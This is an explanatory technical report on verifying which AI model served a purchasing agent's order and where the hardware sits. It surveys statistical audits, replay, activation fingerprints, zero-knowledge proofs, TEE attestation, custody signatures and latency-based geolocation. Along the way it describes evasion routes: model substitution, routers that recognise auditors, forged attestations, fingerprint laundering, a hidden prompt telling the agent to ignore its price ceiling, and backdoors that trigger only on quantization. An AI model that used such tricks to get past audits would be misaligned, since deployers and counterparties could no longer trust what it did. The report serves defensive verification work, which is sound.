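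Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 400 of 1,000 tries, and the suspect picks it in 10 of 50. If both were the same model, the best estimate of its preference for 7 would be 410 in 1,050, so the auditor would expect about 19.5 sevens from the suspect instead of 10. The usual measure of such a gap adds up, over every cell of the table,

*χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected*

Here the sum is 8.0, and an honest service would produce a sum this large only about once in 200 audits. The real test combines five such questions, each asked 50 times.

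The researchers tried it on 16 current models, with each passed off as every other. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus a one-time cost of at most 96 cents to record the genuine model's typical behavior.

Fang and colleagues use obscure facts instead. They look for questions near the edge of a model's knowledge that it always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. They prepared 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, and when they asked the genuine model again, 4.3 percent of its answers changed. Allowing for chance, they flag a service when a little over 8 percent of its answers differ from the expected ones. In their field audit, the two worst services offering Opus reached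 20 and 48 percent.

In the main experiment, the test detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. Auditing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost 67 cents.

These tests also work for closed models, because the auditor doesn't need the weights, only access to a service it trusts to run the real model. But someone has to query the suspect model directly. The supplier exchanges messages only with the purchasing agent, and the agent's instructions affect its answers, so the deployer or a hired auditor would have to run the test. The result also describes the service in general and can't show which model wrote a particular order.

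### Replaying the order on a second machine

Anyone who has the weights can run a request again, but even the same model often gives a different answer the second time. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type and on how many other requests it is processing.

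Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, set to always pick the most likely next word, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services' answers to 100 prompts with those from their own copies of the models, and none matched exactly.

Replay can still work if the checker has the model read the existing answer instead of writing a new one, because one early difference then can't change the rest of the text. In the method from Karvonen and colleagues, the checker feeds in the answer and looks at what the model would have chosen at each token (a word or part of a word). Reading a finished answer also uses the GPU three to five times more efficiently than writing it.

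Models choose partly at random, so the checker also has to reproduce the random numbers. The server gives each candidate token a score, adds random noise multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number, the seed. With the same seed, both machines get the same noise, and only rounding should separate them:

*gap = highest total − total of the token in the answer*

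Suppose the checker reaches the quantity in the motor order and computes a total of 8.52 for "10" and 8.49 for "12". If the quantity in the order is 12, rounding could explain the gap of 0.03. If it is 100, which has a total of 3.10, the gap is 5.42, too large for rounding to explain.

To set a threshold, the checker runs the genuine model on several kinds of honest server and records the average gap in each batch of tokens. It then chooses a value that honest batches rarely exceed, say one time in 100. Accepting more kinds of server as honest requires a higher threshold, which makes small changes harder to detect.

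In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens from honest servers matched exactly. The method separated a 4-bit copy of the model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect servers that compressed only the model's working memory. The standard version of the method failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, and a mixture of GPU types.

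An order for motors may be only 50 tokens long, so the auditor would have to combine it with the agent's other answers from the same session. The auditor also needs the full request, including the price ceiling, which the supplier shouldn't see, so the supplier can't do the check. The server shouldn't choose the sampling seed, because its operator could try thousands of seeds until the model produced the order they wanted. Deriving the seed from the supplier's nonce prevents that. The deployer also has to record the temperature.

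Replay adds no work for the server, and the auditor only has to run the model over each answer it checks once. With closed weights, only the developer and whoever hosts the model for it can do the replay, so an outsider would have to rely on the company to check itself.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal states

While a model processes a token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Two models may choose the same word but will hardly ever have the same activations, so telling them apart takes far fewer tokens when comparing activations than when comparing words. The server has to save some of the activations while it runs the model.

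*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server saves the 128 largest values from the model's final layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects small values more. The server packs the 128 values into 258 bytes by storing the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The checker runs the genuine model over the same text and compares its values with the saved ones.

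Computers store such numbers in two parts, an exponent for the rough size and a fraction for the detail. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents don't match or if the fractions differ too much on average. Honest servers with different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents, while a different model produced at least 125. This gap was wide enough that the researchers saw no false rejections or false acceptances.

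An earlier method, SVIP, uses a small additional model to turn the activations into a label that the checker can verify without running the large model. Checking takes 5.6 milliseconds, compared with 81 for TOPLOC, on a model with 13 billion weights. But Ong and colleagues list a false alarm rate of 3 percent for SVIP, a miss rate of 4.4 percent, and 20 kilobytes of data per token, compared with 8 bytes for TOPLOC. SVIP also needs a trusted third party to train the small model, and it relies on a secret that a dishonest provider might obtain by signing up as a customer.

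Karvonen and colleagues developed their own version, which compresses the activations with random projections. It detected a 4-bit copy after two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than existing methods.

They also describe a weakness of such fingerprints. A server can have a smaller model write the order, then run the genuine model over the finished text once and save the activations. The resulting fingerprint will be perfect, but it proves only that Example-70B processed the order after it was written. The server still has to load the large model, which reduces the saving, but processing a finished text takes less computation than generating it.

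### Zero-knowledge proofs

A server can also prove mathematically that weights with a given digest produce a given answer to a given request. The checker doesn't need the weights to verify this. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals only that the claim is true, so the weights stay secret.

Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. The server turns its work into a claim that two polynomials are equal, and the checker tests that claim at a random point. For example, x² + 1 and 3x − 1 agree only at x = 1 and x = 2, so a checker who picks x at random from a million numbers will notice the difference 99.9998 percent of the time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws from about 2¹²⁴ numbers.

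These proofs were long too slow to use. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a model with 7 billion weights, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Results from November 2026 cover much larger models:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
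| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 megabytes | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. At 50 times, the three-second answer from the earlier example would need two and a half minutes instead of 50 minutes. A proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 US cents, which is negligible for an order of 40,000 euros. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The chance that a false proof passes is about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

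Such a proof requires exact arithmetic, so Solberg first converts the model to whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5 and the original have the same most likely next token 86 percent of the time. Two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of their originals on exams after conversion. The proof therefore applies to a close approximation of the published model. Anyone with the open weights can repeat the conversion and check the converted model's digest.

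Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because an outsider could work them out after about 20,000 proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve doesn't have this problem, but by default each proof confirms only one token, the most likely one after the preceding text. In the motor order, that token could be the quantity, if the request fits into 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token in a reply but applies a looser test, according to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve.

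*FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the approach to commercial APIs. The developer fixes the digest when it publishes the model, so it can't choose different weights later to suit a particular answer. The server has to store about 32 bytes of extra data per weight. For a model the size of Example-70B, that comes to 2.2 terabytes, sixteen times the size of the weights.

A provider can save money by proving only a sample of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits fewer than one request in 100,000. Each proof takes hundreds of times as long as generating the answer, but at that rate the proofs add less than 1 percent to the total work. Such an audit would expose a provider that cheats systematically, but it almost certainly wouldn't include the motor order.

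The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only a small part of the calculation. The server commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals those along one path through the network. The checker needs about 12 milliseconds.

### Four hard cases

**A compressed copy.** Suppose the deployer runs a 4-bit version of Example-70B to save memory. Its digest is different, so the hardware route and the mathematical proofs detect it immediately. Replay needs a few hundred tokens to detect it. TOPLOC separates 8-bit from 16-bit calculation by only a small margin, so the deployer and the verifier might need the same type of GPU. Statistical tests are the weakest method, as their chance-level results on 8-bit copies showed.

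An 8-bit copy of a model can be harmful even if it scores the same as the original in exams. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that behaved normally until someone quantized them, with a success rate of 88.7 percent. Sharif proposes a record for legitimate copies that links the copy's digest to the original's and lists the rounding error in each layer, so that an unusually large error stands out.

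Fine-tuning that changes even one weight changes the model's digest, but the digest doesn't show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights alone and put the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The attested program has to hash that file too, or the deployer could change the model's behaviour without changing the recorded digest.

Someone could train a model to favour one supplier and otherwise behave as before. A test built on random numbers or obscure facts would probably miss the change, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be hard for TOPLOC to detect as well. Replay is more likely to catch it if the auditor replays the order in question, because the genuine model would have given a higher probability to a different answer at the word that decided the order. The auditor should then check the largest gap as well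 as the average, since one odd word barely changes an average over 300 tokens.

A service can use a router to send some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this *dilution*. The test from Fang and colleagues detects it 95 percent of the time when a budget model handles at least 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the pair of models. For a substitute in the same class as the advertised model, the minimum share is 22 to 55 percent. Miao and colleagues can also estimate the share, with a typical error below two percentage points in simulations with 500 answers per question. Both results assume that the router treats everyone alike, but a router that recognises the auditor can send all of the auditor's requests to the advertised model.

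A replay, an attested receipt or a proof applies to one answer, regardless of how the router handled the others. An auditor who samples answers still has to check many of them to catch rare diversions. If a router diverts 1 percent of requests, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted answer.

**A changed system prompt** leaves the weights as they were, so the weights digest can't reveal it. The digest stays the same even if someone has told the purchasing agent to ignore the price ceiling. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly counts two deployments of the same weights as the same model even if they behave differently.

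Some statistical tests wrongly indicate a different model when only the prompt has changed. When the genuine DeepSeek model was told to answer directly, in lowercase or in JSON, the test from Miao and colleagues accepted it at most 1 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues gave five genuine models various business roles and settings, and their test raised no false alarms in 30 trials. This makes their test better for checking the model, but it can't be used to find a hidden prompt.

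Replay, fingerprints and proofs all start from a stated request, so an undisclosed instruction would show up as a mismatch. TOPLOC detected even a short instruction to always praise tacos, which produced at least 67 mismatched exponents against the limit of 38. But the checker has to know the full request, which the supplier doesn't. Having Example-70B copy out a cheap model's order therefore still passes all these checks while the request stays hidden. An auditor who is allowed to read the request would notice the copying immediately.

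The table assumes that the checker has everything the method requires.

| Route | Compressed copy | Fine-tuned copy | Router | Changed system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested weights digest | Detects | Detects, if the digest covers adapters | Detects for each attested answer | Misses, unless the program also measures the prompt |
| Statistical comparison | Often misses | Probably misses small changes | Detects large shares, if the router doesn't recognise the test | False alarm or no reaction, depending on the test |
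| Replay with a shared seed | Detects a 4-bit copy within about 300 tokens | Likely to detect changes that affected the answer | Detects for each replayed answer of sufficient length | Detects |
| Fingerprints of internal states | Detects, though TOPLOC has a small margin for 8-bit | May miss slight changes | Misses, if the real model reads the cheap model's text | Detects |
| Mathematical proof | Detects | Detects | Detects for each fully proved answer | Detects |

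## Showing which data center the machine is in

All the evidence linking the motor order to Example-70B depends on a key inside a processor. The processor's report shows the type of chip and the software it loaded, but not who can open the server's case. The purchasing agent's record gives the server's location as "Example Hosting, Frankfurt, Germany", but the deployer wrote that entry, and the processor's report would look the same if the server were on the deployer's own premises.

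In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and modest equipment could forge its attestations. Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from what their products protect against (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*). A forger can write any measurement, weights digest and receipt key into a report. A deployer with its own server could therefore have a cheap model write the order and still pass all the supplier's checks.

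The proof is only as reliable as the physical security around the server, and a cellar is easier to break into than a cloud data center. Rezabek (2026) writes that TEEs have in effect become a cloud-only technology, because cloud data centers are supposed to keep attackers away from the hardware. Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 article on a forum for Ethereum researchers.

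The usual evidence of a server's location is poor. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF describes it as either a label that an administrator typed in or a guess from the network address, which a VPN can disguise. The measurement doesn't show the location either. Google publishes the start-up firmware of its protected virtual machines, and according to the forum article, anyone can run the same firmware at home and get a report with the same measurement.

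### Tying a chip to an operator

A data center operator can fill the gap with a *custody signature*, a signed statement that a particular machine is under its control:

*custody signature = Sign(operator's key, chip numbers ‖ operator ‖ site ‖ expiry date)*

The supplier's software reads the chip's number from the certificate that comes with the attestation report and looks for the same number in the operator's statement. If the verifier withholds chip numbers for privacy, it has to make this comparison itself and pass on the result.

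Having data center operators sign for their chips' numbers helps even against forged reports. A forger who has extracted the key from a chip outside any data center can put anything in the report, but the report must come with that chip's certificate, and no operator has signed for that chip's number. The forger would need the key from a chip inside the data center, or from a chip he had attacked before it was delivered there.

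A custody signature applies to a machine rather than to each message, so one signature can cover thousands of orders. The receipt links an order to a key, the attestation report links that key to a chip, and the custody signature links that chip to an operator.

### Who signs at each cloud

The large cloud companies each do this differently, and most smaller hosts don't do it at all.

| Host | Who signs | What the supplier can learn | Main weakness |
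|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Nitro Enclaves | AWS alone | The software ran in an AWS enclave | No independent chip maker signs |
| Microsoft Azure | Intel or AMD for the chip, Microsoft for a virtual TPM | The machine belongs to Azure | The chip measures Microsoft's software, not the customer's |
| Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Intel for the chip; Google lists it in a public registry | The host's region and the particular virtual machine | Intel processors only |
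| OVH, OpenMetal | Intel or AMD for the chip | Nothing about the building | No custody signature as of mid-2026 |

Amazon's version is the simplest. A Nitro attestation is a single document with one certificate chain, which leads to AWS, so anyone who checks the software also learns that it ran on an AWS machine. Users of Proof-of-Guardrail, which ran in a Nitro Enclave, got this automatically. But AWS designs the isolation, runs the data center and signs the attestation, and the forum article doesn't count Nitro as a hardware TEE, because it doesn't protect against an AWS insider with access to the machine.

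Azure uses a *virtual TPM*, a software version of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the host provides for one virtual machine. A TPM is a security component that records how a machine started up and signs that record. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's key, which shows that the machine is in Azure. However, the chip's own measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software that Azure runs beneath the customer's system. Microsoft has published that layer's source code but no way to confirm that the running copy was built from it.

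Google had no custody signature for Intel or AMD machines when the forum article appeared in mid-2026, though the author had heard that one was in progress and might arrive by the end of June. Google has since released one for Intel's TDX. By August, Flashbots, a company that runs TEE-based services for the Ethereum blockchain, had added a check for this signature to its verification software.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two checks, the first of which is on the host. Every TDX report comes with a certificate containing a number unique to the processor platform, and Google publishes a registry of its own machines' numbers. Anyone can look up a number with a single web request. The sample entry consists of a region, "us-central1", and the date Google last set up the host's attestation certificates. A region can contain several data centers, so the entry may not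 identify which one the machine is in.

The second check concerns the virtual machine. Google writes a digest into one field of the chip's report:

*owner field = SHA-384(instance number, project number, zone)*

If the purchasing agent ran at Google, the deployer could send the supplier these three values, and the supplier could recompute the digest. A report from another customer's machine would not match. The field proves little until the supplier has confirmed through the registry that the host is Google's, because anyone who starts a virtual machine on their own hardware can fill it in too.

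Both checks reduce the manufacturer's privacy, because the project number, like the chip number, is the same for every supplier and could help suppliers link the manufacturer's orders. The sample registry entry is also unsigned, so the supplier relies on having fetched it from Google's own address and should save a dated copy in case of a dispute.

Google's AMD machines provide weaker evidence of their location. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, AMD's security processor signs for the hardware and firmware, while a virtual TPM managed by Google separately signs for the start-up. Google certifies the virtual TPM's key, and Flashbots notes that the certificate includes the instance and project. But someone could cheat by presenting a rented Google machine's certificate with a chip report from a machine elsewhere.

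A supplier dealing with agents on several clouds has to support all these formats and trust each company's certificates. Small hosts provide no such format, and according to the forum article, a TDX report from OVH is indistinguishable from one made in an attacker's garage.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has designed a format that any host could use, called a *Platform Ownership Endorsement* (POE). It is a signed file stating that the Intel platform with a certain number belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, or a cloud company or fleet manager acting for the owner, not Intel.

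*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires in January 2027, sets out the details. Each file covers one platform and names one owner, preferably by an internet domain such as "csp.example". The verifier compares the full platform number in the file with the one in the attestation report. If they match, it passes on the owner's name and should also pass on the signer's. The relying party judges the owner's name, and the verifier must not accept or reject the evidence because of it.

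As with any other key, the supplier needs to get the signer's root certificate from a source it trusts. It should also ask what "owner" means at this host, because some data centers rent space to customers who bring their own servers. If the deployer were such a customer, an endorsement naming the deployer as owner could be valid, and the supplier would learn from it that the party it was worried about controls the machine.

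The endorsement has no field for an address, so it could support the words "Example Hosting" in the agent's record but not "Frankfurt".

Endorsements can also become outdated. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and there is no built-in way to withdraw an individual endorsement. If Example Hosting sold the server after two years without resetting it, the machine would still appear to be in the data center for another three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and a factory reset when a machine changes hands. The reset gives the platform a new number that doesn't match any old endorsement.

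POE has shipped only in part. In spring 2026, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first release of Intel's tool in the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. That release could read the platform numbers from certificates and reports but could not yet produce signed endorsements. The July draft describes how Intel's generator and verifier handle complete endorsements, so Intel has presumably built more since the first release, but the draft's section on implementations lists no implementations. Flashbots would have preferred POE to a registry that works only for Google, but adopted Google's because it was available.

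### Data Center Execution Assurance

A deployer could run the agent on a machine outside the data center and rent one server inside it. Whenever the supplier asks about the data center, the deployer forwards the question to the rented server and returns its genuine answer. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. Their defence, *Data Center Execution Assurance* (DCEA), links the TEE's report to the machine's TPM so that both have to come from the same chassis.

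Five of the six researchers list Flashbots as an employer. They describe a weaker version for ordinary cloud machines and a stronger one for *bare-metal* servers, where the customer rents the whole machine and installs the software that runs the virtual machines. The stronger version suits the decoy problem, because the customer who controls that software is the suspect. It works in four steps:

1. When the server starts, the physical TPM records measurements of the firmware, the host software and the program that provides virtual TPMs. The cloud company has certified this TPM's permanent key as belonging to a machine in its data center.
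2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements have their approved values. If the deployer alters the host software and restarts the server, the key becomes unusable. The physical TPM signs a digest of the new key's public half.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a digest of the same public key into its own attestation report, so the processor's signature covers it.
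4. The supplier sends a nonce and gets both reports back. It checks Intel's certificate chain and the cloud company's, confirms that the two reports refer to the same key, and compares their records of how the virtual machine started.

For the motor order, the report data from the TEE would grow by one item:

*report data = H(receipt key ‖ H(GPU reports) ‖ weights digest ‖ H(virtual TPM key) ‖ nonce)*

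Rezabek and colleagues say that the cloud's certificate identifies the machine, and that the matching start-up records show that both reports come from it. But they also acknowledge that two servers with identical software produce identical values, so a match alone doesn't prove that the reports come from the same machine. A deployer could install the same software on the machine in the cellar and on the decoy. The proof therefore depends mostly on the locked key. This key works only under the approved host software, so that software must refuse to sign for virtual machines on other servers. A more direct check would be to also look up the processor's number in the cloud company's own list, as Google's registry now allows.

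The scheme depends on large assumptions. The cloud company must keep intruders away from the hardware and certify only TPMs that are in its buildings. Nobody may have tampered with the server before it arrived, and someone must erase its sensitive keys when it leaves. Intel and the TPM's maker must be honest, and their chips must have no undiscovered flaws. The scheme doesn't require the host software to be trustworthy. Under these conditions, the researchers prove mathematically that DCEA is as good as an ideal TEE that can attest to being in the cloud. If the link to the TPM fails, the supplier still has the ordinary attestation, which leaves the machine's location in doubt.

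They built a prototype for Google Cloud's bare-metal machines, since Google was the only provider in their survey with everything the stronger version needs. They then timed each part over 500 runs, some of them on a local server. (The paper says that the TPM tests ran within Google Cloud but also that OVH hosted them in Canada, "based on public IP". It is a reminder of how people normally find out where a server is.)

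| Part | Ordinary cloud machine | Bare-metal machine |
|---|---|---|
| TPM report | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| TDX report | 0.05 s | 1.1 s, on the local server |
| Comparing the two | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

The paper gives a total of about 0.6 seconds, which fits the ordinary cloud machine. On these figures, the stronger version would take about three times as long, though a server could save half a second by producing both reports at once. Neither delay matters for an order of motors.

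On an ordinary cloud machine, the cloud company controls the virtual TPM and also certifies it, so the supplier depends on the company to do both properly. DCEA also doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the virtual machine only at launch and has no registers for what loads afterwards. Arm's design has suitable registers, but the researchers knew of no hardware on sale that used it.

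POE identifies the owner of the hardware but gives no information about the host software, so someone inside a cloud company could run altered software on a properly endorsed machine and try to spy on its guests. DCEA would detect the alteration. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using both.

They also propose a way to tell the supplier less, since the TPM's certificates often contain the cloud region and zone. The measured program inside the virtual machine could compare the two reports itself and release only a yes or no. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could show that the machine belongs to some cloud on an approved list without revealing which one. The cloud companies would first have to publish the lists.

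### The Proof of Cloud alliance

The Proof of Cloud alliance, which shares its name with the DCEA paper, instead sends people to look at the machines, so it doesn't need the host to sign anything. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a registry in which several members check and sign every entry, using audits, facility visits and attestations taken directly from the hardware. No member can change an entry alone. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* compares the registry to vehicle identification numbers.

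The alliance has specified three levels. Level 1 relies on these human witnesses, Level 2 would use DCEA's link between TEE and TPM, and Level 3 would monitor machines continuously. Only Level 1 was running in mid-2026, according to the forum article, and the public could not search the registry, although zkVerify had said in December 2025 that anyone could inspect it.

A witness who reads a processor's number in a locked room provides good evidence that the processor was there that day, but someone could move it the next morning. Witnesses also have to check every processor separately. At 15 minutes each, checking a site with 10,000 processors would take 2,500 hours, and the witnesses would have to start again whenever the operator replaced its servers. The method suits small hosts with a few dozen machines, whose signatures the supplier also has the least reason to trust.

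### A custody statement for the motor order

Google's registry, POE and DCEA all require Intel processors for now, and the purchasing agent runs on an AMD one. The forum article's author knew of no AMD counterpart to POE. The deployer could move the agent, but it asks Example Hosting to sign a statement in a format of its own:

```
"session": {
  "custody": {
    "operator": "Example Hosting",
    "site": "Frankfurt, Germany",
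    "chips": ["...", "...", "..."],
    "customer_access": "none",
    "valid_until": "2026-12-31T00:00:00Z",
    "signature": "..."
  }
}
```

The list covers the processor and both GPUs. According to the access line, customers can't enter the server room, so the deployer, as a customer, can't either. The short validity period limits the damage if the server moves. The supplier's software wasn't built to handle this format, so someone at the supplier has to read the document and then get Example Hosting's public key from a source other than the deployer.

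### Trusting the cloud company after all

TEEs were supposed to make it unnecessary to trust whoever runs the server, so a reader of the forum article objected, asking whether its message was that TEEs don't work and "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS".

The author replied that TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that a large cloud company's custody prevents that access. Rezabek and colleagues make an economic argument, treating the data center as a disinterested third party that would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. The forum article quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, making a similar point: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

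This works well for the motor order, because the supplier mainly worries that the deployer is lying about the model, and a cloud company has no interest in whether a factory buys ten motors or a hundred. The TEE also still makes an attack harder. If the host software is sound, an administrator who wants to read the agent's memory has to get equipment past the guards and attach it to a running machine, and colleagues might notice.

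The answer is weaker if the cloud company has a stake in the outcome. Google makes models, accelerators and servers, so if an agent runs a Google model in a Google data center, the cloud company is no longer a disinterested third party. Reputation is also a weaker safeguard at a small host. A scandal might put Example Hosting out of business, but so might a bad year, and a deployer could offer it more money than its reputation is worth.

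The three large clouds also don't let outsiders verify all of the host's software. The forum article concludes that customers of all three currently have to trust the operator. Intel reports that regulated businesses, such as banks and hospitals, want attestations checked by a service separate from the company that owns the servers, and it offers such a service for Google's machines. A separate service removes one of the cloud company's opportunities to lie, but the company still has access to the hardware.

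### When a government orders the operator to help

The argument from reputation holds only if misconduct could become public, but a government can order an operator to cooperate and keep quiet about it. The forum article cites US national security letters, which demand records from a company and can forbid it from telling the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

The article overstates the reach of such a letter when it suggests that one would probably yield everything. By law these letters reach only limited records, such as a subscriber's name and billing details, and the authorities would need a warrant or another surveillance power to get the contents of an order. Whatever the type of legal order, an operator under compulsion could record traffic around the TEE or interfere with its firmware updates without anyone touching the chip. The author also speculates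 that a government could make a chip maker hand over keys, which together with the operator's help would defeat the TEE completely.

A custody signature offers no protection here, because the order could require the operator to sign a false one. Witnesses from several countries would be harder to compel all at once, but they would see only the building, not the network.

Using several operators makes tampering easier to detect but exposes secrets in more places. Suppose the deployer ran the purchasing agent in both Frankfurt and Toronto. If one operator tampered with the order, the deployer could detect it by replaying the answer on the other machine. Comparing two fresh answers wouldn't work, because even machines that haven't been tampered with produce different texts. But both machines would hold the price ceiling, and either government could try to obtain it. The article mentions cryptographic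 methods that split a secret so that no single operator has all of it, but these slow the work down and add network traffic.

The supplier can at least find out which governments might demand its data, but the building's address is only part of the answer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that a US company controls in another country. If a US company ran the Frankfurt data center, courts in two countries could demand the supplier's prices, so for this purpose the operator's name in the custody statement matters as much as the city.

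## Showing where a chip is

The location "Frankfurt" in the purchasing agent's record comes from Example Hosting, and so far the supplier has to trust the company. Timing the chip's reply to a message can test the claim. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second must be near the computer that sent the message.

Most work on this idea comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the rules by buying through other countries. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. The motor supplier wants to know that a chip is in Germany, which takes more precision than showing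 an export official that it isn't in China.

### How delay limits distance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a check that uses *landmark servers*, computers at known places. It works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip can be.

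The signal has to travel both ways, so

*distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2*

Light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and routers hold messages in queues. (A microwave link carries signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so someone who went to the trouble of building one could answer in the same time from 1,200 kilometres away.)

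Signing takes time too, and every millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The enclave in Proof-of-Guardrail needed 98 milliseconds to produce a report. A chip that slow would add 9,800 kilometres, more than the distance from Frankfurt to Beijing. Distance bounding avoids this problem because the landmark times only a very fast exchange, in which the chip combines secret random bits it fixed in advance with bits from the landmark. The chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

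One landmark gives a circle, and several circles overlap in a smaller area. Suppose that landmarks in Amsterdam, Zurich and Prague each get a reply from the purchasing agent's GPU after 6 milliseconds, so that it is within 600 kilometres of all three cities:

| Landmarks used | Possible area | Some cities inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.1 million km² | Frankfurt, Strasbourg, Paris, Berlin, London |
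| Amsterdam, Zurich | 430,000 km² | Frankfurt, Strasbourg, Paris |
| Amsterdam, Zurich, Prague | 230,000 km² | Frankfurt, Strasbourg |

The remaining area is slightly smaller than the United Kingdom. It excludes Toronto by thousands of kilometres but still includes Strasbourg, in France, so the supplier can't yet tell which country's courts have jurisdiction over the machine. If a landmark in Frankfurt got a reply within one millisecond, the machine would have to be within 100 kilometres of the city, and therefore in Germany.

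### What a cheat can and can't do

An operator can't make a distant chip seem nearer than it is, because its replies can't travel faster than light. A chip in Toronto, about 6,300 kilometres from Frankfurt, needs at least 63 milliseconds to answer a Frankfurt landmark over fibre, and routing the reply through a proxy in Germany only lengthens the trip. The operator can delay a reply, but that enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, so the chip seems farther away.

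This protection depends on treating the delay as an upper limit on distance. Some methods instead turn each delay into an estimated distance and search for the point that best fits all the estimates. An operator who delays the replies to some landmarks and not others can then push the estimate towards a false position. With ordinary internet pings, a computer can also appear closer than it is by sending its reply before the request arrives. A fresh nonce prevents this because the chip can't sign a number it hasn't received.

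The timer measures the distance to whichever machine holds the key. If someone copied the key out of the GPU, a cheap computer in Frankfurt could answer the landmarks while the GPU worked in another country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Confusing two chips is more likely in a large data center, which has thousands of the same type.

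### Tests and costs

Researchers have tested the delay method on NVIDIA's H100, the type of GPU in the purchasing agent's record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the prototype rudimentary but successful. The test used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which doesn't state the method's accuracy in kilometres.

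*Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that 2022 work by Katharina Kohls and colleagues located ordinary networked computers with a median error under 100 kilometres. An estimate off by that much would usually still place a Frankfurt server in Germany. But half of the errors exceed the median, and the error might be larger for a GPU that signs slowly.

In another report titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, acknowledges that delay gives a much less precise location than GPS but considers delay harder to fake. GPS also works badly in data centers because the walls block its signals.

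IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are compatible only if most landmarks can run on existing servers, as in the H100 test.

### Inspections, declarations and reports

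An official who doesn't want to measure delays can send an inspector, demand a sworn declaration or rely on the operator's own report.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Landmark and chip | Copy the chip's key |
| On-site inspection | Inspector | Move the chips before or after the visit |
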